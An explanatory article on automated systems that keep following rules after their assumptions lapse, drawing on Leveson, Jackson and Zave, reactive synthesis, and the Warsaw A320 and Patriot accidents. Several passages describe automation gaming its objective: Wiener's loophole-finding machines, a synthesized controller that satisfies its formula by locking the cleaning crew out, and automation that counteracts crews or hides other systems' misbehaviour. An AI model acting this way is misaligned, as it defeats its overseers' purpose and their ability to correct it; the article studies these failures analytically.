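# Automated systems that keep following rules after their assumptions have lapsed

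## What it means for a rule to outlive its assumptions

An automated system's rules do what their designers wanted only under certain conditions. A thermostat that starts a heater when a room falls below a set temperature keeps people warm only if its thermometer is in the room they use. A railway signal that turns red when a train enters the track ahead prevents collisions only if the track circuit detects every train. If such a condition stops holding, the system can keep following its rule exactly and do harm, although no part of it has broken. This happens in aircraft, hospitals, financial trading and, more recently, software agents that run on language models.

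In a hypothetical laboratory on a public plaza, a computer called the site controller runs the doors, ventilation and loudspeakers. It follows two rules. The first is that if the air sensor detects a contaminant, the controller records the building as contaminated and keeps the doors locked until the cleaning crew enters a release code. A clean air reading does not end this quarantine, because residue can remain on surfaces after the air has cleared. The second is that during a quarantine, the loudspeakers tell the crowd on the plaza every two minutes to move to the north gate.

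One afternoon there is a leak. The doors lock, the crowd hears the message and leaves, and a crew from an outside contractor cleans the building. Nobody has told the crew about the code. Three weeks later the building is clean, but the doors are still locked and the loudspeakers are still playing directions for a crowd, though the plaza is empty. A technician who tested the sensor, the locks, the computer and the speakers would find them all working.

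### The control loop

The safety engineer Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, analyses arrangements like this as control loops. A sensor measures something about the controlled process, here the building and the plaza. The measurement updates the process model, the controller's internal picture of the process's state. A rule, which Leveson calls a "control algorithm", uses the process model to produce a command. An actuator carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor reports the change to the controller as feedback. A thermostat's process model may hold little more than the current temperature and the setpoint, while one for air traffic control needs a very large number of variables.

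The rule reads the model and never the world. What keeps the laboratory doors locked is a stored value that reads "contaminated", whatever the state of the building. Assumptions enter at every point of the loop:

| Part of the loop | In the example | What has to be true | How it can stop being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Air sensor in the main duct | Air in the duct matches air in the rooms | A renovation reroutes the ducts |
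| Process model | Stored value "contaminated" | Somebody clears the value once the building is clean | The crew does not know about the code |
| Rule | Broadcast while the quarantine lasts | A crowd is standing on the plaza | The crowd goes home |
| Actuator | Loudspeakers | People on the plaza understand the message | A festival brings visitors who speak other languages |
| Feedback | A switch on the bolt reports "locked" | An extended bolt means a shut door | Somebody props the door open and the bolt slides out into air |

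Real accidents have included cases like the one in the feedback row. Leveson describes plants, including Three Mile Island, where the panel showed whether electrical power had been sent to a valve, and operators mistook this for the valve's position.

The laboratory's two rules fail for different reasons. The process model's contamination variable has the wrong value, while the model has no variable for the crowd, so no sensor reading could correct the broadcast. Leveson says incompleteness like this is the most common mismatch between a model and its process. She adds that no model is complete in an absolute sense, and that designers should aim for one complete enough that the system never breaks a safety constraint when using it.

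Whether a command is dangerous depends on when the controller gives it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of course slides on a hazard-analysis method built on Leveson's model, describes an unsafe command in four parts: the controller, whether it gives or withholds the command, the command itself, and the context. The example is a chemical reactor in which a catalyst generates heat and water carries the heat away. "The computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open" describes a hazard, but without the last clause it describes routine plant operation. The slides sort unsafe commands into four types, and the quarantine belongs with those that the controller stops too soon or applies too long, since locking the doors was right on the first day.

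### Assumptions and guarantees

An assumption is a condition on the world, the equipment or the users that must hold for a rule to work as its designers intended. A guarantee is a property that someone claims the system will have if its assumptions hold. An assumption has lapsed when it is false in the situation where the system now applies the rule, whether or not it was ever true.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the relation between the two a precise form for cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and moves physical equipment. They describe a configuration $u = (w, e, m, x)$ by four things: the real system $w$, the environment $e$ it runs in, the model $m$ that the designers analysed, and the artifacts $x$ they used at design time, such as training data or calibration logs. An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a property of the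 model and its artifacts, which a designer can establish without touching any equipment. An operational guarantee $G$ is a falsifiable claim about the real system in its real environment. The assumption $A$ is a statement about the whole configuration, and it connects them:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". If the model has the property and the assumption holds for this model and this real system, then the real system has the property too.

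Suppose the laboratory's designers prove that the doors always reopen within an hour of the end of cleaning, using a model in which the crew always enters the code. The proof will still be correct in fifty years, because nothing in $m$ or $x$ has changed. But the environment $e$ has changed because a different crew came, and rechecking the proof would not reveal that change.

$A$ implies $G$, but if $A$ is false, $G$ may still be true. A system can therefore run on a false assumption for a long time without harm, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the assumptions behind it were true. Leveson's account of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* gives an example in which the controller is a human captain. He could not see the bow doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them, so he could only assume that the crew had closed them. They were open, the ship capsized after leaving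 Zeebrugge, and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with her bow doors open and arrived without incident.

Li and colleagues require an assumption to be satisfiable and falsifiable, meaning that it is true in at least one possible configuration and false in at least one other. This rules out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict. Their example of an assumption that spans all four elements is "no distribution shift", meaning that the data a system meets in service follow the same distribution as the data its designers trained and calibrated it on. Some runtime monitors, which are separate checks that run alongside a system, use conformal prediction, a method that computes from past cases how far to trust a model's outputs. If the new cases come from a different distribution, the monitor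 still reports a confidence figure, but the past cases no longer justify it.

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers published between 2014 and 2024. They hold that engineers rarely state such assumptions in a precise and testable form. The sample is academic and leaves out research on how people interact with these systems, where the contractor's missing code would belong. So the count probably shows that assumptions are numerous and varied better than it shows which ones cause trouble.

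### Literal-minded machines

Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, traces the concern to a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about "literal-minded machines". Wiener returned to the theme in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*. He recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In Wiener's industrial version, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The stock of unsalable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

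Wiener's explanation concerned information as much as power. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand, because the limbs send back no signals about their position. Wiener argued that people may likewise be able to change a machine's course but lack the information that would lead them to do so, especially when the machine works faster than they can follow.

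Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, define the idea more narrowly. They call an automated system literal-minded if it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. When the two differ, the system's actions suit the model but not the actual situation. Wiener's idea was broader. One of his examples was "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for the death of his son. The world had not changed, but the wish left out what the man cared about. The narrower definition excludes that problem and is the one that suits laboratory study.

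A mismatch of this kind does most damage, on Dekker and Woods's account, when the automation is "strong", "silent" and "difficult to direct".

Automation is "strong" when people have delegated authority to it. On a modern airliner, envelope protection can take control from the pilots when its inputs indicate that the aircraft is leaving the safe range of flight. The designers and the industry, rather than the pilots on board, gave it that authority. Automation is "silent" when it has low observability, meaning that the people in charge cannot readily see how it is configured, what it is doing or what it will do next. It is "difficult to direct" when they cannot smoothly change its behaviour as conditions change without reverting to manual control.

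The laboratory controller meets every criterion if its panel reads "quarantine active" with no date, and if the only way to stop it without the lost code is to cut the power, which would also shut off the ventilation. The broadcast is just as wrong as the locked doors, but it is weak and harms nobody unless a passer-by obeys it. There was far less chance to recover in Dekker and Woods's main case, the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

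Woods now applies the same analysis to AI agents and adds the human supervisor to it. The machine's model can stop matching the world, and the supervisor's model of both can stop matching either. He draws on Rayo and colleagues (2025), who re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents and found that automated systems can counteract a crew's attempts to recover and can hide the misbehaviour of other automated systems. These events show that this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

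### Neighbouring failures

A component fails when it no longer does what its specification requires, as when a lock jams or a sensor dies. Leveson argues that failure can only be defined relative to such requirements and to assumed operating conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say the brakes failed, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance. She also gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software shut down the descent engines in response to a signal from the landing legs, as its requirements specified, and the spacecraft was lost. More reliable parts would not have prevented the loss, because every part had met its specification.

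The distinction is not always clear, though, because one part's failure can break an assumption that another part relies on. If a broken sensor feeds a false reading to working software, the software follows its rule in a situation the rule did not fit. Investigators who look only at the sensor will miss this second problem.

Some rules are wrong from the start. A controller that responded to a leak by blowing the laboratory's air out over the plaza would do harm in the situation its designers wrote it for. The quarantine rule, by contrast, works as long as the crew enters the code. A rough test is to look for a plausible condition under which the rule would do its job. The problem is the assumption if someone can state such a condition, and the rule itself if nobody can.

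A system can also exploit a loophole in its objective, scoring well by the stated measure while defeating its purpose. Wiener foresaw this for machines that learn strategy from war games. He wrote that if the game's rules for victory do not match what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival. This could happen even if the machine had a perfectly accurate picture of the world, and a better picture might only help it find the loophole sooner. The laboratory controller, by contrast, does not search for strategies and would behave well if its picture were right. Wiener's bottle factory could be an example of either problem, because "maximum productivity" may have been a poor objective all along or a sensible one that depended on steady demand.

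### Ordinary errors, ordinary fixes

One view is that each of these accidents is just a familiar kind of design error with a familiar remedy, and that no general theory of machines that follow rules too literally is needed. On this view, if software can act on false readings from one bad sensor, engineers can fit a second and compare the two. If a quarantine can run on for weeks, they can put a timer on it.

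Dekker and Woods reply to this view on several grounds. Similar events keep recurring in largely unrelated industries, such as medication infusion and stock trading, yet designers still treat each one as a problem specific to their own application. Analysts who find a way out afterwards have time and knowledge that the people in the situation lacked. People also often define "the automation" so narrowly that it excludes sensors, alerts and supervisors, and under that definition it is true that the automation did not fail. Finally, Dekker and Woods cite theoretical work on hard limits to how robust a system with high autonomy and high authority can be, and conclude that some gap between model and world is unavoidable.

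Other papers place the fault elsewhere. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), a paper on flight decks, accepts that automation can perform as designed and still lead to safety events. It proposes displays that show the crew the automation's state and behaviour. Such displays would address much of what Dekker and Woods call silence. They would help less in the plaza, because a display can only show variables that the system holds, and the site controller holds none for the crowd. *Machine Failing* (2024), on military accidents, starts from an older dispute between normal accidents theory and its standard rival, high reliability theory. Normal accidents theory holds that the causes of accidents lie deep in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that small mishaps spread fast. The study itself focuses on flaws in how armed forces acquire systems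 and develop software, which people can correct.

Much depends on whether designers can list the assumptions in advance. Using a timer to end the quarantine after 48 hours relies on the assumption that cleaning never takes longer. Using a camera to silence the loudspeakers when the plaza is empty relies on the assumption that the camera can detect people in the dark. Each repair is easy and, in hindsight, obvious, but it adds a new assumption. Case-by-case repair still helps, since a laboratory with the timer and the camera is very likely safer than one without, and an industry that fixes every known case does accumulate protection. Dekker and Woods base their argument on a close reading of two accidents and a list of others, and do not compare accident rates between teams that adopt their approach and teams that patch. Their practical demand is modest and holds up fairly well against this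 objection. They want developers to treat misbehaviour by strong, silent automation as a top-level failure mode in risk analysis, testing and assurance. For the laboratory, this would mean asking, while the doors are still open, who enters the release code.

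## How specifications leave assumptions out

The laboratory's programmers build and test the software against a specification, which is a statement of what a system must do. This one would require the doors to unlock when somebody enters the release code. The programmers can write, test and hand over the software without knowing whether anybody will enter the code, which depends on the cleaning crews.

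### Jackson and Zave's scheme

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, show why specifications come out this way. They separate a customer's wishes from facts about the world, and both of these from instructions to the programmer. A requirement describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. Domain knowledge, which they call "environment properties", describes what is true of the world whatever the computer does. A specification describes how the computer must behave at the points where it touches the world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation as

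$$E, S \vdash R$$

where $E$ is the domain knowledge, $S$ the specification and $R$ the requirement. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ can be deduced from $E$ and $S$ with no further knowledge of the world. $E$ has the same role here as the assumption that carries a guarantee from a model to a real system.

Jackson and Zave's example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The turnstile signals the computer when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier halfway, but not when the visitor has gone through. The computer can only lock and unlock the barrier. A programmer cannot implement the requirement as it stands, because the computer cannot detect entries. A proper specification mentions only events that the computer shares with the world, constrains only events that the computer controls, and depends only on what has already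 happened.

Facts about the turnstile close the gap. Nobody can enter without pushing first, so entries never exceed pushes. If the computer can keep pushes from exceeding coins, the requirement follows:

$$\text{entries} \le \text{pushes} \le \text{coins}$$

The mechanism ensures that the first inequality holds, and the computer has to enforce the second. The computer cannot make people pay, so it must lock the barrier once visitors have used up the coins. Hydraulic damping gives it time to do this, since at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next visitor can push. The specification therefore requires the computer to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push that uses the last coin. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits for part of this time before locking, because another coin may arrive and make locking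 unnecessary.

Suppose the damping fluid leaks after some years, and the barrier swings through in 400 milliseconds. A second visitor can now push the barrier and get in free before the lock engages. The software still locks the barrier within 760 milliseconds, so it will pass a test against $S$. But $E$ is now false, so $R$ no longer follows.

Jackson counts it as an advantage of specifications that programmers can reason about the software without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement. This is a sensible division of labour, but the programmers then work from a document that omits the reason for the 760 milliseconds. In his example of a lift, a sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification can omit both distances and simply require the computer to switch off the motor when the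 sensor comes on. If worn brakes let the car coast 14 inches, it will stop almost six inches too high, and a programmer who rereads the specification will find nothing about coasting.

Jackson's remedy is to write $E$ down as part of the requirements work and have people who know the environment check it. He admits this is difficult because $E$ has to describe the world as it will be after the system is installed, and a new system can change traffic patterns or people's habits in ways that are hard to predict. He also admits that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. The turnstile example includes one such exception. Jackson and Zave do not know what the mechanism does if it receives two lock signals in a row, so they claim nothing about that case and write a specification that prevents it.

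### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger. The aircraft had been in working order, but its automatic systems did not register a landing until nine seconds after its first wheels touched the runway.

An A320 stops mainly with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Full spoilers or reverse thrust in flight could cause a crash, so designers want the crew to have them only on the ground. They need a measurable stand-in for "on the ground", and the A320's designers chose the compression of the shock absorbers in the two main landing legs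 and the speed of the main wheels. The table gives the conditions and timings from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

| Device | Condition for it to work | Time after the first main wheels touched |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, or wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots | Fully extended after 11 seconds |
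| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed | Began to move after about 12 seconds, full reverse after 14 |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs turning faster than 0.8 of a computed reference speed | Began to act after about 13 seconds |

(Elsewhere the report gives the threshold for the brakes as 72 knots.)

The tower had warned the crew of Lufthansa 2904 of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can make an aircraft lose lift close to the ground. Ladkin's annotated *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that pilots often carry extra speed as a reserve against windshear, and that if the loss of airspeed never comes, they land fast and the wings keep generating lift over the runway. The crew added 20 knots. A storm front was passing over the airport, and the wind had shifted behind them. At touchdown, the tailwind was 18 knots, above the limit of 10,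 and the aircraft's ground speed was 170 knots.

The pilot had banked slightly right against the crosswind, so the right leg touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Compressing one shock absorber takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. At that speed the wings were still carrying too much of the aircraft's weight, and the left leg did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

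The condition on wheel speed might have detected a light touchdown like this, but it also required both main legs, and the runway was covered in water. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw concluded that the aircraft had aquaplaned, meaning its tyres rode on a film of water, probably from the start of the rollout. High speed and three worn tyres may have contributed. The brakes depended on wheel speed alone and started about four seconds after the left leg registered contact, so the wheels were evidently slow to spin up. The same weather front caused both spoiler conditions to fail, although they look independent. Its wind led the crew to land fast, and its rain flooded the runway.

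The pilot tried the brakes after the first contact, found that they did nothing, and asked his colleague to help. The crew also selected full reverse thrust, but they had no way to override the lock-out on the reversers or the spoilers. The Commission later recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override.

Jackson distinguishes terms for things people can observe directly from terms defined by a formula. A warehouse's expected stock is calculated from recorded deliveries and withdrawals, while its actual stock is what is on the shelves. The two match only if nobody steals anything. Similarly, pilots can observe whether an aircraft is on a runway, but "on ground" in the A320's logic was a formula based on the shock absorbers and wheels. The assumption that this formula matched the fact was part of the domain knowledge, and it was false for nine seconds.

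Those seconds used up 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway. The aircraft crossed the end at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres beyond it. The Commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres more to stop. It did not calculate whether earlier braking would have prevented the overrun, but its figures allow a rough answer. The average deceleration during the rollout was about 2.1 metres per second squared. From 170 knots, or 87.5 metres per second, the stopping distance at that rate is

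$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{87.5^2}{2 \times 2.1} \approx 1{,}820 \text{ metres}$$

and the aircraft had 2,030 metres left when its right wheels touched. Even without a lock-out, though, the devices take a few seconds to act. If the same braking had begun four seconds after the first touch, the aircraft would have stopped almost exactly at the end of the runway. Water might have made the braking weaker at the higher speed, so an overrun may have been unavoidable. The delay probably did turn a slow overrun, or none, into a crash.

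The Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and actions, and listed the design of the braking logic and limited information in the operations manual as further influences. The crew could have abandoned the landing, and the aircraft's own display showed them the tailwind. These facts are compatible with false domain knowledge as an explanation. The crew's choices took the aircraft into a situation where $E$ did not hold, and the braking logic then followed its specification.

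### Requirements that a false assumption satisfies

An assumption can be written into the requirement itself instead of a separate list of facts. The requirement then takes the form "if $A$ then $G$", where $A$ is the assumption and $G$ is what the system must do. This makes the assumption explicit, but when $A$ fails, the system can comply without doing anything useful.

Suppose the laboratory's owners replace the release code with a sensor that tests surfaces for residue. The new requirement is that if the sensor gives a clean reading, the door unlocks within an hour.

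| The sensor gives a clean reading (A) | The door unlocks within an hour (G) | "If A then G" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Met |
| Yes | No | Broken |
| No | Yes | Met |
| No | No | Met |

Some years later the owners retire the sensor on a day when the door happens to be locked. There will be no more clean readings, so only the bottom two rows can apply, and the requirement is met in both. Even if the door stays locked forever, it complies, and an automatic check would report success every day for the rest of the building's life. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction, which means the system meets an "if A then G" requirement only because $A$ is false. The third row is no better, because a door that opens during a leak also complies unless another requirement forbids it.

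Logicians read "if A then G" as $\lnot A \lor G$, meaning that either $A$ is false or $G$ is true. Jackson distinguishes his own relation, $E, S \vdash R$, from an implication of this kind. His specification $S$ is unconditional, so the turnstile's computer must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds whether or not the damping works. Under a specification of the form "if A then G", the system no longer has to meet $G$ once $A$ is false.

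This gap in the specification may do little damage when people write the software by hand. A programmer who reads the new requirement will probably handle a missing sensor sensibly, for example by adding an alarm, without being told to. The gap matters much more when a program writes the controller, because that program may have only the formula to work from.

### Controllers generated from a formula

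In reactive synthesis, a designer writes a specification as a logical formula, and a tool generates a controller that satisfies it. The tool treats the task as a game between the controller and its environment. At each step, the environment makes a move, such as a sensor reading, and the controller responds, for example by locking a door. The controller wins if the infinite sequence of moves makes the formula true. The tool looks for a strategy that wins whatever the environment does.

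For specifications in general temporal logic, the usual language for statements about "always" and "eventually", the worst-case computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar (2006), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, showed that a restricted form is far cheaper to solve, in time polynomial in the number of states of the game. The form is called generalized reactivity(1), or GR(1):

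$$\Big(\theta_e \land \Box\rho_e \land \bigwedge_{i=1}^{m}\Box\Diamond a_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta_s \land \Box\rho_s \land \bigwedge_{j=1}^{n}\Box\Diamond g_j\Big)$$

The left side holds the assumptions about the environment, and the right side holds the guarantees the system must deliver. $\theta$ describes the starting conditions. $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually", so $\Box\rho$ requires every step to satisfy $\rho$, and $\Box\Diamond a$ means that $a$ happens infinitely often. For the laboratory, $\rho_e$ might be that the sensor never reads clean and contaminated at once. One of the $a_i$ might be that clean readings keep coming, and one of the $g_j$ might be that the door keeps unlocking.

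The whole formula is an "if A then G", so it has the same gap. Suppose a wiring fault makes the sensor read both clean and contaminated for a single step. Then $\rho_e$ has not always held, so the left side is false for the entire run, whatever happens later, and the implication is true. From that step on, any behaviour of the controller is formally correct, including locking the door forever or opening it during a leak. Many tools use a stricter reading, under which the controller must obey its own step rules until the environment breaks one of its own, but this adds no requirements after the break.

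An assumption that something will happen again and again, such as a sensor giving a clean reading, has no identifiable moment of failure. However long the sensor has been silent, it might still give a clean reading tomorrow. The controller therefore cannot tell from its own observations that the assumption is false, even if the owners retired the sensor years ago.

A controller can also satisfy the formula by making the assumption false. The cleaning crew has to go through the door to remove the residue. If the controller locks the door while the crew is outside, a clean reading never comes, so the assumption fails and the formula is satisfied. Letting the crew in and unlocking the door afterwards also satisfies the formula, which does not rank either strategy above the other. A tool that searches for any strategy satisfying the formula can therefore turn an unreliable assumption into the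 kind of loophole Wiener feared in war games, even if the controller does no learning after it is installed.

Dropping the assumptions would remove the gap but might leave no winning strategy. For example, no controller can guarantee a clean building if nobody ever cleans it. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the assumptions and change the consequences of breaking them.

Bloem, Greimel, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2009), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, look for a controller that keeps the ratio of system failures to environment failures low. A single faulty reading then permits only a limited amount of misbehaviour. Ehlers and Topcu (2014), in *Resilience to Intermittent Assumption Violations in Reactive Synthesis*, rewrite a GR(1) specification so that an ordinary tool will produce a controller that tolerates occasional violations. The designer can also compare designs that tolerate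 different violations. Both methods suit temporary faults, but a retired sensor fails at every step, permanently. Under a ratio, its failures keep permitting system failures. A controller built for intermittent faults relies on normal service resuming, which never happens with a retired sensor.

The forced failure needs a different repair. *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) adds the condition that the controller must always leave the environment able to fulfil its "again and again" assumptions. A controller that locks the crew out breaks this condition, so the paper's algorithm will not produce it. The condition does not raise the asymptotic complexity of the computation. It does not help when the environment breaks an assumption on its own, as when the owners retire the sensor.

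*Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2016) replaces true and false with five grades of truth. The statement "always $p$" gets the top grade if $p$ holds at every step. The lower grades, in descending order, are for when $p$ holds at every step from some point on, keeps recurring, holds at some steps but eventually stops, and never holds. An implication is fully true only when the guarantee's grade is at least as high as the assumption's. For example, if a specification assumes that a sensor always works, and the sensor misses a few readings but then works without a break, the implication is fully true only if the guarantee also holds at every step from some point on.

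This is a large improvement for temporary faults, but the retired sensor is still a hard case. Suppose the assumption is that, at every moment, the sensor has given a reading within the past hour, and the guarantee is that, at every moment, the door has unlocked at least once within the past day. The sensor worked for years and then stopped for good, so the assumption gets the second-lowest grade. The guarantee needs only the same grade, so a door that unlocked properly in its first week and never again still satisfies the formula.

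Bloem, Ehlers, Jacobs and Könighofer (2014) reviewed several such approaches in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* and judged that each fell short of at least one of the goals they had set. All these methods are also limited because they start from a list of assumptions that somebody has already written, so they could not have revealed that the laboratory's broadcasts depended on a crowd.

### Which assumptions researchers write down

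Li and colleagues' survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems gives some idea of what such lists contain. Of these papers, 43 come from verification, 36 from control and 25 from runtime assurance, which studies checks on systems in operation. The researchers searched each paper for its guarantees, the stated or implied conditions behind them, and any remark about what would happen if a condition failed. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume". They then sorted the 423 assumptions they found under 14 labels in four broad categories, and a second person coded 10 to 20 per cent of the sample as a check.

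The assumptions received 637 labels, and one assumption could carry several. Of these labels, 53.8 per cent concerned the model, meaning either the mathematical form the researchers chose for the system or how closely it matched the real system. Another 19.0 per cent concerned conditions on the outside world, covering other agents, faults, human behaviour and ready-made tools such as simulators. Physical conditions, including timing and the system's starting state, made up 18.7 per cent, and sensing and perception made up 8.5 per cent.

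The Warsaw accident mainly involved sensing, the smallest category. Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27 per cent of the guarantee labels, yet the assumptions behind safety claims seldom concerned what the system could measure or recognise. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses take accurate sensors for granted. They cite an exception in which the safety proof explicitly assumes that no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length, a limit an engineer could test a real sensor against.

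The papers also rarely stated conditions specific to neural networks, although many of the systems use such networks. Most papers treated a network as one more mathematical function and did not state what its training had to achieve. Many safety claims also held only if the system started within a particular set of states, a condition that someone reusing the result could easily miss.

The researchers also tried to write each assumption as a formula and recorded which logical tools they needed. Across the 423 assumptions, they recorded 2,299 uses of these tools, of which about 69 (3.0 per cent) were temporal logic, the language of GR(1). So even a perfect repair for GR(1) would probably not address most of the assumptions in this sample.

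Probability, distributions and statistics accounted for 14.1 per cent. Papers often replaced an uncertain quantity with a fixed bound, and a reader then cannot tell how likely reality is to exceed it. Li and colleagues recommend stating two risks separately:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over runs of the finished system, and the guarantee may fail in a fraction $\alpha$ of them. The outer probability is over the data the designers happened to collect, and $\delta$ is the risk that this data was unrepresentative and the guarantee fails more often than $\alpha$.

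The counts are more reliable than the inference that assumptions went unstated. The researchers based that inference on their expectation that sensing and neural networks should have come up more often, but they had no independent measure of how often. They also acknowledge that they may have used their broadest label, for the mathematical form of the model, for conditions that belonged under narrower ones. Some of the apparently missing sensor assumptions could therefore have been counted under that label.

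The survey shows even less about industrial practice. Li and colleagues chose papers by keyword and left out those without clear guarantees, so their sample probably over-represents modelling and under-represents systems in service. A researcher with a page limit may omit a condition that a manufacturer's engineers would record. A survey of publications also can't show whether a manufacturer has recorded assumptions that nobody has looked at since certification. Li and colleagues suggest interviewing engineers and studying real project documents to investigate industrial practice.

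## Assumptions that fail through time, reuse and changed surroundings

An assumption can be true when engineers make it and become false later, even if nobody changes the rule that depends on it. The laboratory's quarantine rule worked until a different cleaning crew arrived. Investigators have documented similar failures in a missile battery that ran longer than its designers expected, in rocket and trading software that engineers reused for a new purpose, and in hospital software whose surroundings changed.

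### Time: the Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, which combines a radar, a control computer and missile launchers, was protecting the Dhahran air base but did not fire at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the battery had been running for over 100 hours and that its radar was searching for the Scud in the wrong place.

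The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about Mach 2. They also expected each battery to move often to avoid detection, so it would run for only a few hours at each location. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5.

When the radar detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be when the radar next scans. It then processes radar returns only from the range gate, a region around that position. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, so a timing error puts the gate in the wrong place.

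The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out from GAO's figures how this produced the error. In binary, 0.1 has an endless repeating expansion:

$$0.1 = 0.0\,0011\,0011\,0011\,0011\,0011\,0011\ldots_2$$

The computer kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. Because the pattern repeats every four digits, the dropped part is the original number moved 20 places to the right, or $0.1 \times 2^{-20}$. The stored value was therefore

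$$0.1 \times (1 - 2^{-20}) \approx 0.0999999046$$

Every time the computer calculated was too small by a factor of $2^{-20}$, or about one part in a million. After 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, the error was

$$360{,}000 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.3433 \text{ seconds}$$

The table gives GAO's figures for the clock error and the shift in the range gate. The last column extrapolates from a measurement from Israel, where the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent.

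| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) | Shift as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

GAO's distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) it gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much. For an aircraft at Mach 2, the same clock error would move the gate about a third as far as the table shows.

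The rounding error alone doesn't explain the miss, however. As Skeel points out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and both times should have been wrong by the same proportion. Suppose the pulses come at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and write $\varepsilon$ for $2^{-20}$. The calculated interval is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)t_2 - (1-\varepsilon)t_1 = (1-\varepsilon)(t_2 - t_1)$$

For pulses a second apart, the error is about a millionth of a second, however long the battery has been running.

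Skeel's explanation is that programmers had adapted the software for fast ballistic missiles during the Gulf conflict. They added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an old, inaccurate time from a new, accurate one:

$$t_2 - (1-\varepsilon)t_1 = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon t_1$$

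The extra term $\varepsilon t_1$ grows for as long as the battery runs. The old code relied on both times having the same error, and after the improvement they no longer did. Skeel does not name the source of this account, but it explains why a tiny rounding error could matter in a calculation where it should have cancelled. On his account, the battery would not have missed the Scud without both the long run and the incomplete change to the code.

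The Army had two weeks' warning, as the Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February. Officials thought the Israeli use was atypical and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not use the data to work out when a battery would stop being effective. This needed only simple arithmetic, since a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours implies a shift of 50 per cent after 20 hours.

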